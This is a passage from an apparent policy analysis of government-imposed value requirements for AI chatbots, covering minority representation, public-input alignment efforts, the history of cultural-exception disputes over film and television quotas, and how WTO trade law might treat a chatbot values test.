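The objection is strongest when the question concerns the government itself. Officials might at least try to represent public opinion on religious clothing, but they have an obvious interest in what a chatbot says about whether the president should resign. The objection does not apply to a requirement that chatbots explain local inheritance law. European human rights law supports a similar objection in broadcasting. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, cite a 2012 judgment against Italy in which the European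 Court of Human Rights held that programs should reflect the variety of opinions in society as far as possible.

### A minority inside the state

The philosopher Will Kymlicka observed that a state "unavoidably promotes certain cultural identities, and thereby disadvantages others". The argument for protection assumes instead that a state will protect everyone inside its borders from outside values. In the invented survey, a chatbot that matched the whole country perfectly would still be (45 + 54 + 9) / 2 = 54 points away from the religious minority. The minority would be poorly represented even without censorship, because it is only a tenth of the reference population.

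*Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) compared six Chinese and four Western open-weight models on 21 languages and language variants. The Chinese models were better at Mandarin, but otherwise the two groups had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.93. The Chinese models were good at French and German but sometimes couldn't identify Uyghur or Kazakh, which millions of Chinese citizens speak. All the models were small, and larger ones may do better. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the Chinese government was pressing developers to support minority languages, even though China's official values include equality.

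Abiri and Towfigh argue that a minority could once choose its own books and websites but can't build its own base model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs more text than most minorities have. A religious school that uses a chatbot then also brings in secular reasoning. They probably overstate how powerless minorities are, since retraining an open-weight model can cost only thousands of dollars. But a community might still need the state's approval to offer a retrained model to its own members, and a value requirement would then block this cheap way to escape the majority's defaults.

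A state can help a minority without setting a value requirement for chatbots, as Switzerland did when it trained Apertus on Romansh. A value requirement would also increase pluralism if it required chatbots to answer well in minority languages or to describe minority beliefs in terms their followers would recognize.

### A rule that voters chose

A requirement adopted by an elected parliament is harder to dismiss. France's principle of laïcité, or state secularism, goes back to a 1905 law separating church and state, and many French people see it as protecting individual freedom. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), researchers gave GPT-3, an American model from 2020, an official French text in support of the principle. Only one of its 12 responses kept the original meaning. The others recast the principle in terms of American arguments about religion and confused secularism with hostility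 to Muslims.

A French rule that chatbots must explain laïcité as French law defines it would correct a foreign misunderstanding, and chatbots could still explain why some French Muslims oppose the ban on conspicuous religious symbols in state schools. If the rule also required chatbots to endorse the ban, it would limit voters' chance to hear the case against it, which they didn't agree to give up by electing the parliament that passed it. A 55% majority is enough to pass a law, but the other 45% may try to win the next election, and they can't do that fairly if everyone's chatbot gives only the majority's reasons.

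Democracies also restrict some speech. The European "right to be forgotten", for example, lets people have some information about themselves removed from search results. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, distinguish laws like this, which require an omission, from laws that make a chatbot assert something false. They think developers should obey omission laws, interpret them as narrowly as possible and tell users about the omission where the law allows. When a law compels a false statement, they think a chatbot should refuse to discuss the subject if it can, and that otherwise the company must obey or leave the market.

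Their distinction works well for facts but less well for opinions. If a chatbot calls a school ban just, nobody can check that claim and show it is false. A more useful test for opinions is whether the chatbot can still make the opposite case.

### Changing a default and removing a view

A chatbot remains steerable if its national setting applies only until the user asks for something else. In the invented country, it might begin with the case for a ban but write an equally good case against one on request. Users can't get the case against a ban by asking if the state has removed it.

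Defaults still matter, because most people won't ask for another view, and some won't know that one exists. OpenAI calls its models' defaults powerful. A default answer that mentions the other main opinions in a sentence would make it easier for users to ask about them. It would also matter whether users could change the setting privately, because few people would ask for a dissident's view if they had to prove their identity first.

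Changing a default also has to change the model's answers, and this works unevenly in current models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues got far more varied answers with one extra instruction, but telling models to answer a survey as a Chinese person barely moved their answers toward those of Chinese participants. Huang and colleagues found that models were better at picking the action that fit a value than at choosing as a person with that value would, with accuracy up to 6.6% lower on the second task. An official could therefore point to a setting for other views that does very little. Testers could check such a setting by asking the model for each side's best argument and having people who hold that view rate it.

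Users often can't tell a default from a removal, or know who ordered either one. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) reports that the Oversight Board filed freedom of information requests in five countries about official pressure on AI companies, and that all five were declined. Without such records, a user who gets no answer can't know whether the reason was a law, a private request from an official or the company's own caution.

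### Who may speak for a population

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, asks developers to specify whose judgments define success: those of the whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. Specifying this makes the choice visible but doesn't settle who is entitled to make it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats that question as separate from whether a system behaves well. A chatbot could give excellent answers and still lack legitimacy if the people it affects don't accept the authority of whoever chose its objectives.

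AI companies have asked the public directly what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic (2023) invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Most statements had broad agreement, although the voters formed two distinct opinion groups. The company turned the results into 75 principles.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's published rules. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some of its rules as a result.

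These participants had little power. OpenAI chose the requests, decided which proposals to adopt and didn't ask participants to approve the final wording. They all had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The 80% figure also depends on how one of OpenAI's models interpreted the rules. OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits, including that so much automation may make the process less legitimate.

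Summarizing the public's views can also remove disagreement. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the standards that OpenAI's participants had written for individual requests. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the Islamic context or a discussion of male power. A shorter version of the dataset, limited to four compatible standards per request, kept a standard about the effect on gender equality and dropped the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short version often favors the dominant views among participants, few of whom are likely to have known rural Senegal.

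An elected government has a better claim than a company's panel to speak for its country, because voters can remove it. That claim is stronger on what people may do than on what they should think, and it is weakest on questions about the government's own record. The Chinese Communist Party can't make the same claim for its twelve values, because citizens never had the chance to reject them in a competitive election.

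A government could also help without choosing the answers. Its statistical office could survey people on contested questions and publish the results, with separate figures for minorities, and developers could use them to decide which opinions a chatbot should include. The surveys would need to be repeated regularly, because OpenAI-funded research teams gathering public views on AI found that opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. In a country where people fear giving officials the wrong answer, someone other than the government would have to run the survey.

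## The cultural exception for film and television

The longest-running dispute over national culture and foreign products concerns film and television, in which American companies are the biggest exporters. France, Canada and some other countries defend a cultural exception, the position that cultural goods and services should be exempt from some free-trade obligations. The United States has mostly wanted films to follow the same rules as other exports. Governments have fought over this since the 1940s with quotas, treaties and threats of tariffs. The results are a rough guide to what may happen if value requirements start to keep foreign chatbots out of a market.

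### Screen quotas in the 1947 trade agreement

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 generally requires a government to treat imported products no worse than domestic ones. Article IV makes an exception for cinema by letting a government set a screen quota, which reserves a minimum share of showing time for domestic films. The government must calculate the quota over at least a year and may not divide the remaining time among foreign suppliers. If France reserved 30% of screen time for French films, for example, it couldn't reserve another 20% for Italian films. Quotas that already favored a particular foreign country could continue, but not above their level of 10 April 1947.

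Article IV also makes screen quotas "subject to negotiation for their limitation, liberalization or elimination", so trading partners could ask for cuts from the start. According to the WTO's *Article IV Special Provisions relating to Cinematograph Films*, an official guide to the clause's history, the first American draft would have prohibited such quotas. In the early 1950s West Germany promised not to introduce a quota above 27%, and in 1956 it negotiated a release from that promise.

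The clause covers films shown in cinemas and does not mention television. In the early 1960s the United States argued that limits on foreign television programs technically broke the rule on equal treatment, though it accepted that some of Article IV's principles might apply to them. A working party could not agree, and GATT members adopted none of the resolutions drafted in 1962 and 1963. The question was still unresolved when Europe introduced its own television quota.

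### The 1989 directive and the 1993 negotiations

In October 1989 the European Community adopted the Television without Frontiers directive, mainly to let channels broadcast across its internal borders. The directive also required member states to ensure, "where practicable", that channels reserved most of their airtime for European works, not counting news, sports, games and advertising. That qualification let governments excuse a channel that fell short. American studios still objected, because Europe's new private channels were buying a lot of American programs.

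Whether a program counts toward the quota depends on where its makers are based, not on its message. A French police drama counts as European even if it copies an American one scene for scene. A value requirement instead applies to what a chatbot says. The closest equivalent to a film quota in AI policy is probably Russia's condition that Russians control the developer of a sovereign or national model.

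In 1991 the United States requested consultations over the television limits, a formal step that can lead to a ruling. The Community replied that broadcasting was essentially a service, whereas GATT governs trade in goods. Governments were already negotiating the first world agreement on services in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, and the argument moved to those talks.

According to the legal scholar Bernier (1998), a working group on audiovisual services met a few times and gave up. The subject then attracted little attention until the spring of 1993, when artists across Europe began to campaign. In October, President Clinton insisted that audiovisual services "must be included in any GATT accord" and said the matter concerned jobs as well as fairness (*Statement on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, 1993). The deadline for the entire Uruguay Round was 15 December, so the dispute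 over films threatened an agreement that covered far more valuable trade.

The Community proposed a clause recognizing the special nature of culture and sought a guaranteed right to subsidize audiovisual industries, but both proposals failed. It then announced that it would make no specific commitments on audiovisual services, and the round closed on time. Grant's *'Jurassic' Trade Dispute* says the two sides ended the feud by "agreeing to disagree".

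Under the services agreement, a member's duties to open its market and treat foreign suppliers equally apply only to the services it lists. Europe left audiovisual services off its list, so it could keep its quotas and subsidies even though the agreement contains no cultural exception.

A separate duty, to treat all trading partners alike, applies to every service unless a member claims an exemption. That duty would have conflicted with treaties that give films from selected countries the same benefits as local ones. *MFN exemptions in the audiovisual sector* (2018) lists the exemptions that members claimed, including one that lets Albania favor works of European origin to promote cultural values. That exemption has no end date, although exemptions under the agreement are normally meant to last no more than ten years.

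Europe's solution is less secure than a real exemption because audiovisual services remain part of the agreement, and other governments can ask for commitments on them in any new trade negotiation. A large market such as the European Union can keep refusing, but a smaller country may agree in exchange for something else it wants.

### The 2005 UNESCO convention

Supporters of the cultural exception next sought a treaty outside trade law, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted one on 20 October 2005. The *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) permits governments to regulate and fund culture, support public media, and ensure that domestic works are among those available in the country. It expressly allows rules on language.

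UNESCO adopted its convention on cultural diversity by a vote of 148 to 2. The United States and Israel voted against it, and Australia, Honduras, Liberia and Nicaragua abstained, according to the European Festivals Association's *Adoption of a Unesco Convention on Cultural Diversity* (2005).

The American ambassador to UNESCO, Louise Oliver, explained her government's opposition the next day, in the U.S. Department of State's *On-the-Record Roundtable on the Convention on Cultural Diversity* (2005). She mainly objected that states could use the convention to control what their citizens see, read and hear. She also considered its terms too vague and complained that the French had begun to count wine and foie gras as cultural goods. She feared that governments would use the convention to escape their trade obligations. The United States had proposed 28 amendments, including the words "consistent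 with international obligations", and the other members had rejected them all.

Article 2 of the convention addresses the fear of state control by forbidding anyone to use the convention to infringe human rights, including freedom of expression. But no court enforces that article, so a government that censored foreign films in the name of diversity would risk little more than criticism.

The fear about trade was mostly unfounded. Under Article 20, parties are to take the convention into account when they interpret other treaties, but the convention doesn't modify their rights and obligations under those treaties. A country that has promised to admit foreign films therefore can't use the convention to justify breaking that promise. Disputes about the convention go to negotiation, then mediation if both sides want it, and finally a conciliation commission. The parties only have to consider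 the commission's proposal in good faith, and a state can opt out of conciliation when it joins.

The convention would support some national AI policies better than others. Public funding for a model that works in Romansh or Khmer resembles the funding and language measures the convention lists. A ban on chatbot answers critical of the ruling party would be hard to reconcile with Article 2. It is also doubtful whether a chatbot's answers are "cultural expressions" at all, because the convention defines these as the result of the creativity of individuals, groups and societies.

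UNESCO has begun to consider AI under the convention. An 18-member expert group proposed an additional protocol for the digital environment, partly because of the challenges of AI, according to the IFCCD (2025), an international federation of cultural coalitions. The Canadian coalition CDCE (2025) reported that the parties agreed in June 2025 to study the idea and update their guidelines for generative AI. The convention's governing committee recommended a protocol in February 2026. The parties still have to adopt it, and their next conference is in 2027.

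The committee postponed the AI guidelines for further work. The IFCCD (2026) had objected to recognizing a "right to use AI" in the name of artistic freedom and wanted stronger protection for copyright. Both groups campaign for the protocol, so their accounts of its progress may be optimistic. Their main concerns are artists' income and the place of human work online. UNESCO expects generative AI to cause artists significant income losses by 2028, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). A protocol written for these purposes might require platforms to promote human-made or local works, but would probably do little to regulate a chatbot's political answers.

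### South Korea's screen quota

Three months after the UNESCO vote, South Korea halved its film quota, one of the best known in the world. It had required cinemas to show domestic films for part of the year since 1966, and by the 1990s the minimum was 146 days. The United States had tried to end the quota in talks on an investment treaty. Those talks stopped in 1999 because South Korea would not repeal it, according to MEAA, the Australian union for media and entertainment workers.

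When the two countries considered a broader free trade agreement, Washington required a cut in the quota before talks could start. On 26 January 2006 the South Korean government announced that the minimum would fall in July from 40% of the year to 20%, or 73 days. HanCinema's *Screen Quota Cut Clears Way for Trade Deal With U.S* reports that Finance Minister Han Duck-soo argued the domestic industry had become competitive enough. The US trade representative, Rob Portman, welcomed the decision the same day and also pointed to the industry's success (USTR (2006)). The trade agreement, concluded in 2007, records the quota at 73 days, so South Korea can't simply restore the old level.

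South Korean filmmakers fiercely opposed the cut, but the quota had little effect at the time. A 40% minimum doesn't constrain a cinema that already gives domestic films half its screen time because audiences want them. The government was giving up protection against a future decline. Domestic films' share of admissions did fall, from about 64% in 2006, an unusually good year, to about 42% in 2008, but it returned to nearly 60% by 2013 without the old quota. Even in 2008, their share was about twice the new minimum, so the remaining quota can't explain much of the recovery.

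### Canada's exemption and the right to retaliate

Johnson's *CUSMA Cultural Exemption* explains that Canada obtained a written exemption for cultural industries in its 1988 free trade agreement with the United States and kept it in the two North American agreements that followed. Article 32.6 of the current treaty exempts Canadian measures on cultural industries from most of the agreement's obligations (Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*).

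The same article allows the other countries to respond. If a Canadian measure would break the agreement if not for the exemption, the United States may take a measure of "equivalent commercial effect". According to testimony to Canada's parliament published by openparliament.ca (2020), the response need not concern culture, and the United States would probably choose the industry where it would hurt most. Suppose a Canadian rule cost American streaming companies $600 million a year. If the two governments measured the rule's effect by that cost, the United States could match it with a 10% tariff on $6 billion of Canadian cars or farm products.

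The threat of retaliation alone can be enough to resolve a dispute. In 1995 the United States prepared to retaliate after Canada's broadcasting regulator took Country Music Television, an American channel, off Canadian cable. The channel and its Canadian rival settled the next year by forming a partnership.

Streaming has revived the conflict. A 2023 law allows the regulator, the CRTC, to make foreign streaming services support Canadian programs and help viewers find them. The CRTC first set the contribution for large services at 5% of their Canadian revenue, and some of them challenged it in court. In May 2026 it raised the figure to 15%. In early June, as talks on renewing the trade agreement approached, the government ordered a review. The government also offered the industry $600 million in public money, according to Stephens, in *The CRTC Streaming Announcement, and CUSMA*.

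Stephens doubts that Canada needs the exemption for this levy. American industry groups argue that the levy breaks the treaty's ban on requiring investors to use domestic content. If they are right, Canada would have to invoke the exemption and expose itself to retaliation. Stephens replies that the chapter on services applies instead, and that the levy treats foreign services no worse than Canadian ones. No panel has ruled on either argument. Stephens also doubts that it matters much whether Canada needs the exemption, because the United States has recently imposed tariffs on Canada on other grounds.

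The trade talks ended in August despite Canada's concession, partly over the streaming rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that American demands would have affected Canada's ability to protect its culture, including the French language. In September the government still planned to eliminate the payments, according to a court filing cited in *‘Nothing further to report’* (Legree, 2026). But in November the culture minister said that streaming companies would eventually have to pay and declined to say when, according to *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay* (Van Dyk, 2026).

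### What happened to the markets

American films still dominate European cinemas. In 2025 they accounted for 62% of admissions and European films for an estimated 31%, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Asia drives global box office growth while European films hold strong locally* (2026). The European share was well above its pre-pandemic average.

It is hard to tell how much of the 31% is due to government support. The 1989 quota applied to television, and governments more often support cinema with subsidies. National shares also change too quickly for policy to be the main cause. Danish films' share of their home market rose from 23.3% in 2024 to a record 37% in 2025, when the number of Danish releases roughly doubled (Celluloid Junkie, *UNIC's 2026 Annual Report Published at CineEurope*, 2026). Japan has no screen quota, yet the three biggest films there in 2025 were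 all Japanese (Celluloid Junkie, *Global Cinema Attendance Inches Up, But the Recovery Belongs to Asia*, 2026). Subsidies may help sustain a film industry between successes, but a large audience that prefers films in its own language probably matters more than a quota.

The European Union extended its television rules to streaming in 2018. At least 30% of the titles in a streaming service's European catalog must be European, and the service has to make them easy to find. Member states may also require financial contributions, as France does by requiring large services to spend at least a fifth of their French revenue on European and French works.

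A service with 6,000 titles therefore needs 1,800 European ones. It can meet that number cheaply by buying old films, because the quota counts titles, not viewing time. British titles still qualify after Brexit. But Netflix and its competitors also commissioned new series from European producers and released them worldwide. One of these, the French crime series *Lupin*, became an international success in 2021. The quota wasn't the only reason for such investments. Netflix released the German series *Dark* in 2017, before the 2018 rules, because local programs attract local subscribers and sometimes find an audience abroad.

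Streaming companies could comply with national rules without building a separate service for each country. They added European programs to a platform that still offered American ones, and viewers elsewhere gained access to the European programs too, which made the global catalog more varied.

### Lessons for a forecaster

Few of these conflicts produced a formal ruling. The table lists the main disputes, including two that the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on, one about magazines and one about China's imports.

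| Dispute | Formal step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European television quota, from 1989 | Consultations, no ruling | Europe kept the quota |
| Country Music Television in Canada, 1995–96 | US investigation, no ruling | The companies settled |
| Turkish tax on foreign films, 1996–97 | WTO complaint, no ruling | Turkey agreed to equalize the tax |
| Canadian magazine rules, 1990s | WTO ruling | Canada lost |
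| South Korean screen quota, 1999–2007 | None | South Korea halved the quota |
| Chinese limits on imported films, books and music, from 2007 | WTO ruling | China lost on most points |
| Canadian streaming payments, from 2023 | No trade case so far | Unresolved |

Two of the seven disputes ended in a ruling. The true proportion is probably lower, because governments settle many minor disagreements before they become public. The WTO has received more than 600 complaints since 1995, and only a few concern film, television or publishing. A dispute over a chatbot rule will therefore probably appear first as a demand in trade talks.

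Bargaining power explains the outcomes better than legal arguments do. Europe could refuse commitments in 1993 because the United States also wanted the rest of the Uruguay Round. South Korea wanted a trade agreement enough to make concessions before talks began. Governments that gave way usually reduced a measure or replaced it with public money, and seldom abandoned cultural policy altogether. The South Korean and Canadian concessions both came shortly before major trade talks, so the start or renewal of a country's trade agreement may be a useful warning that its value requirement is at risk.

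The quotas did not divide film and television into separate national markets. Europeans still watch mostly American films in cinemas, and the largest streaming services operate in many countries. This history is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a streaming catalog can offer both French and American series, while a chatbot usually gives one answer to a question. A rule that requires chatbots to include a local view could work like a streaming quota and leave other views in place, but a rule that forbids an answer is closer to film censorship. Distributors have often responded to censorship by cutting a scene for one country only.

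## How world trade law would treat a value requirement

Suppose country A lets a chatbot operate only if at least 90% of its answers on an official test fit the nation's values. A chatbot from a company in country B scores 84%, so A blocks it. Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, so B's government complains on the company's behalf.

The WTO has not yet ruled on a chatbot. The closest precedents concern magazines, online gambling, and imported books and films. In each case a panel of trade specialists ruled first, and the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, then reviewed the panel's reasoning. Appellate Body rulings don't formally bind later panels, but panels usually follow them.

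### Good or service

GATT requires equal treatment for nearly all goods, whereas GATS, the services agreement, requires it only for the services a country has listed. B would therefore prefer the chatbot to be classified as a good, and A would prefer it to be classified as a service.

Canada tried A's argument in a dispute over magazines. In 1993 Sports Illustrated began publishing an edition with American articles and Canadian advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WTO Rules on Canada Law on Magazines*. Such editions threatened to take advertisers from Canadian magazines. Canada already banned importing them, and in 1995 it added a tax of 80% of the value of the advertisements in each issue.

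When the United States complained, Canada replied that the tax fell on advertising services, for which it had made no promises under GATS. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this defense in *Canada* (1997). A magazine's articles and advertisements may each resemble services, but together they form a physical product, and Canada taxed each issue. GATT and GATS can also apply to the same measure, so a country can't avoid its obligations under one by invoking the other.

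A chatbot on a website has no physical form, so a panel would probably treat it as a service. A toy with a built-in chatbot is a good, so the goods rules would apply if A blocked its import because of what it tells children. The boundary between goods and services can become odd. *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* (Roessler, 2011) discusses a question raised by other scholars, whether a paper lottery ticket turns limits on lotteries into limits on trade in goods.

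Downloaded software is the least settled case because WTO members have never agreed whether it is a good or a service. For years they promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but that promise has lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

### What country A has promised

If the chatbot is a service, B has to find a commitment in A's list that covers it. Most countries wrote their lists in the 1990s, and many followed a 1991 WTO classification that has no entry for chatbots. B would point to "data processing", which many countries opened to foreign companies. A would answer that a program that discusses history and politics belongs with audiovisual or news services, where far fewer countries made commitments.

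Two rulings favor B by reading old promises broadly. In the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2005), the complainant was Antigua and Barbuda, whose companies took bets from Americans over the internet. The United States had listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" without any limits. It insisted that it had never meant to include gambling, but the Appellate Body decided that the entry covered it.

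China had promised to open "sound recording distribution services" and argued that this meant only physical recordings, such as CDs. The panel found that the promise also covered music sent over the internet. 經貿法訊 (2010), a Taiwanese trade law newsletter, reports that the Appellate Body largely upheld the panel's findings because it considered the words general enough that what they cover can change over time. A therefore could not defend itself simply by saying that chatbots didn't exist when it made its promises.

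A country that promises full market access may not limit the number of suppliers. The United States broke this rule by banning all remote gambling, which amounted to a quota of zero, even though the ban also applied to American companies. A's test is different because any chatbot that passes may enter. A panel would probably treat it as a quality standard, unless A issued only a fixed number of permits or no chatbot could realistically pass.

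For quality standards, GATS mainly requires a country to administer its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially. Secret tests or unexplained grades could breach that duty, but the duty is a weaker basis for a complaint. Antigua made a claim of this kind against the American gambling laws, and the panel rejected it.

### Equal treatment

B would next claim that A favors its own chatbots. The duty of equal treatment protects only services that are alike, so A could argue that a chatbot without the required values is a different service from one that has them.

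Canada made a similar argument about magazines, saying that articles written for Canadians serve a different purpose from articles written for Americans, so the magazines don't compete. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, finding that Canada's Maclean's, despite its Canadian content, competed directly with the American newsmagazine Time, although neither would compete with a chess magazine. The ruling applied a broader test for taxes on goods, so it doesn't settle the matter for services. But two general chatbots that compete for the same users probably count as alike, even if they give different answers about the king.

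A single test for everyone can still discriminate in practice, for example if A gives only domestic companies the practice questions. But GATS doesn't require a country to make up for disadvantages that come with being foreign, so B's company can't complain merely because it knows less about A's history.

B would also need the results for most applicants, not just a few, and A might refuse to publish them. Antigua named four American companies that took remote bets without being convicted, whereas an Antiguan operator was convicted. The panel based a finding against the United States on these five cases, but the WTO Appellate Body reversed it because nobody had shown how many suppliers there were, how often the authorities prosecuted, or why they sometimes didn't.

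### The public morals exception

Even if B proves that A broke a promise, A can still win under the public morals exception, which appears in both agreements and allows measures "necessary to protect public morals". The panel in the gambling case defined public morals as a community's or nation's standards of right and wrong conduct. GATS also allows measures to protect public order, but only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

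After the panel ruling on Chinese publications, the American Society of International Law noted that each country has some freedom to define its own morals. A could probably invoke the exception for answers about sex, religion or the family. Political loyalty is a harder case because the WTO did not have to decide whether criticism of a ruling party is a moral matter. The United States had not disputed that the material China banned could harm public morals there.

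The argument is usually about whether the measure is "necessary". A panel considers how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much the measure restricts trade. It then compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives. The panel has no formula for weighing these factors, but the measure must be much closer to indispensable than to merely useful.

A would have to supply evidence, either past results or a well-supported prediction, that its test helps protect public morals. It would have to rule out an alternative only if B proposed it. A would then need to show that the alternative would not give the level of protection A has chosen, or that it would impose an undue burden, and some extra cost would not be enough to count as one.

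The American gambling laws passed this test. The United States argued that online betting is fast and anonymous and can be done alone, which makes money laundering, fraud, addiction and gambling by minors harder to control. The panel accepted most of this but faulted the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua. The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding because the outcome of negotiations is uncertain and so cannot be compared with a law. A would therefore not need to consult B before adopting a value requirement.

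A necessary measure can still fail because of how a country applies it. The exceptions begin with a clause that forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. The United States claimed that its gambling laws treated everyone alike, but another statute appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States couldn't show that its gambling laws still applied to those companies, and its defense failed for that reason alone. B could test A's rule for the same weakness by putting the official questions to A's domestic chatbots. If they give the same answers that got B's chatbot blocked, and A still allows them on the market, A's defense could well fail.

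### Why China lost

The case closest to a value requirement concerned China's controls on imported publications, films and recordings. China reviewed their content before letting them in. According to *WTO Rules Against Chinese Trade Restrictions on Books, DVDs, Music, and Films*, by CECC, a US congressional commission on China, China argued that cultural products could seriously harm public morals and that reviewers had to check imports at the border.

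In China, the companies that imported books and newspapers did most of the reviewing, and only companies wholly owned by the state could import them. China also barred companies with any foreign investment from importing publications, films or recordings. But when it joined the WTO, it had promised to let all companies in China trade in goods. The dispute was about whether the public morals exception could excuse breaking that promise.

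Without challenging the review itself, the United States proposed that Chinese officials do all the reviewing, which would allow any company to import. China objected that review was expensive and that it could ask only state-owned companies to pay for a public task. It added that companies with foreign investors might not understand Chinese values.

The WTO Appellate Body rejected both reasons in its appeal ruling, *China* (2009). China had given no estimate of the cost. A company with foreign shareholders could hire the same reviewers as a state-owned one, so ownership had no proven effect on public morals. China also required the number and location of publication importers to follow a state plan, but told the panel that the plan was not written down. The panel had found that a limited number of importers would be easier to supervise. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because China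 hadn't proved that the plan limited the number.

China also failed to show that it couldn't adopt the American proposal. Its officials already made the final decisions on films, recordings and electronic publications, and Chinese law allowed them to charge fees for reviewing books. The table compares the two main Chinese rules with the American gambling laws.

| | US laws against remote gambling | China's rule that importers be state-owned | China's state plan for importers |
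|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the aim | Very high | High | High |
| Contribution to the aim | Accepted | Not shown | Not shown |
| Restriction of trade | Significant, but online risks helped to justify it | Shut out all other companies | Lower, since it barred no type of company by itself |
| Alternative | Negotiations, which don't count | Not needed for the result | Review by officials |
| Result | Necessary, but lost over horse racing | Not necessary | Not necessary |

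China therefore lost on the question of who could import, but it could still reject any book or film after review. The Appellate Body said China didn't have to adopt the American proposal, as long as it found some lawful arrangement. The legal scholar Qin thought compliance would nevertheless force China to restructure its censorship system, which it was apparently unwilling to do. Qin's view is plausible for books, because the state-owned importers were also the censors.

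### Three versions of country A's rule

If A's test is open to every supplier, A has a good chance of winning. B may be unable to show any breach, in which case A doesn't need the exception. If B does show one, its best argument is probably that the test contributes little to A's aim, because developers can train for known questions and people in A may find the forbidden opinions through a search engine. Evidence that approved chatbots answer A's citizens differently would strengthen A's case.

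B could also propose alternatives, such as a warning label or a filter for the subjects on which its chatbot failed. A would reply that a label doesn't stop anyone from reading the answer. The filter is a stronger proposal, because A already accepts chatbots that give one bad answer in ten. If a filter raised the chatbot's score from 84% to 90%, A would find it hard to explain why it had to block the whole product.

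If A has promised equal treatment but lets only domestic companies take the test, it would probably lose a trade dispute. A developer's nationality doesn't determine what its chatbot says, and A could give foreign chatbots the same test. Russia's two official statuses have this weakness because both require Russians to control the developer. Russia might instead rely on the exception for national security, at least for power stations and similar users. Governments disagree about how far a panel may question a country's use of that exception.

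Even in this version, B's victory would only entitle its company to take the test. The company could still fail.

A purchasing preference is the safest form of value requirement for A. The main equal-treatment duties in GATT and GATS don't apply when a government buys something for its own use and not for resale. A could openly prefer domestic chatbots for its ministries, or buy only those that reflect its values.

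An optional WTO agreement on government procurement fills part of this gap. About fifty members have joined, including the United States and the European Union but not China or Russia. They must treat one another's suppliers equally in the types of purchases they have listed, when the contracts are worth more than set amounts. They also may not write technical specifications that create unnecessary obstacles to trade, although this agreement has a public morals exception too. The American rules on ideological neutrality set the same conditions for American and foreign models, so another member would have little basis for a complaint unless officials graded foreign models more harshly.

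The exclusion covers only what the government itself buys. If A told private banks to use only certified domestic models, it would be regulating the banks' purchases, and its normal trade commitments would apply. Russia's law allows such restrictions in some sectors.

GATT also lets governments subsidize domestic producers, including by buying their products, but the form of the subsidy matters. Canada's heritage department paid the post office to carry Canadian magazines at reduced rates. The WTO Appellate Body compared the lower rates to a tax cut and held that they didn't qualify as a payment to publishers. If a national model counted as a good, a cash grant to support it would be easier to defend than a discount on state services.

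### Digital products and source code

Some newer trade agreements avoid the choice between goods and services by creating a category of "digital products". These include the agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico and the CPTPP, a mostly Pacific agreement whose members include Japan, Australia, Vietnam and the United Kingdom. Both define digital products as programs, text, video, images, recordings and similar items in digital form that are produced for commercial sale or distribution and can be sent electronically. A member may not treat another member's digital products worse than comparable ones. Unlike the main duties in GATS, this duty applies unless the agreement makes an exception.

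A chatbot app that users download fits the definition easily. It is less clear whether the clause protects answers that a model abroad generates for one person, because the user never receives the program and nobody produced the text for general sale. B would argue that the chatbot is a computer program whether people download it or use it remotely.

The clause forbids only discrimination, so A could keep a test that domestic chatbots also have to pass. Both agreements also adopt the public morals exception from GATS, and their digital trade chapters don't cover government purchasing. Canada's exemption for cultural industries also applies to digital trade.

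The clause could matter for Vietnam, whose AI law requires respect for the country's cultural values. If officials enforced that duty only against foreign chatbots, Japan could complain on behalf of a Japanese developer. The United States could not, because it isn't a CPTPP member. Neither China nor Russia belongs to either agreement. RCEP, a large Asian trade agreement that China joined, left digital products and source code for later discussion.

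The North American agreement and the CPTPP also bar members from demanding a foreign company's source code, the instructions programmers write, as a condition of selling its software. A values test can work without source code because examiners need only the chatbot's answers. Russia's draft procedure, for example, relies on access through an API.

A demand for a model's parameters would be harder to classify. Parameters are numbers produced by training rather than instructions that someone writes, so they probably don't count as source code. The North American agreement also protects algorithms expressed in source code, but that wording doesn't clearly cover parameters. The agreement lets regulators obtain source code for a specific investigation or examination if they protect it from disclosure. The CPTPP clause applies only to mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.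 Governments negotiated both texts before chatbots became widespread, and a company that wants to keep its parameters secret should not rely on them.

### What country B could gain

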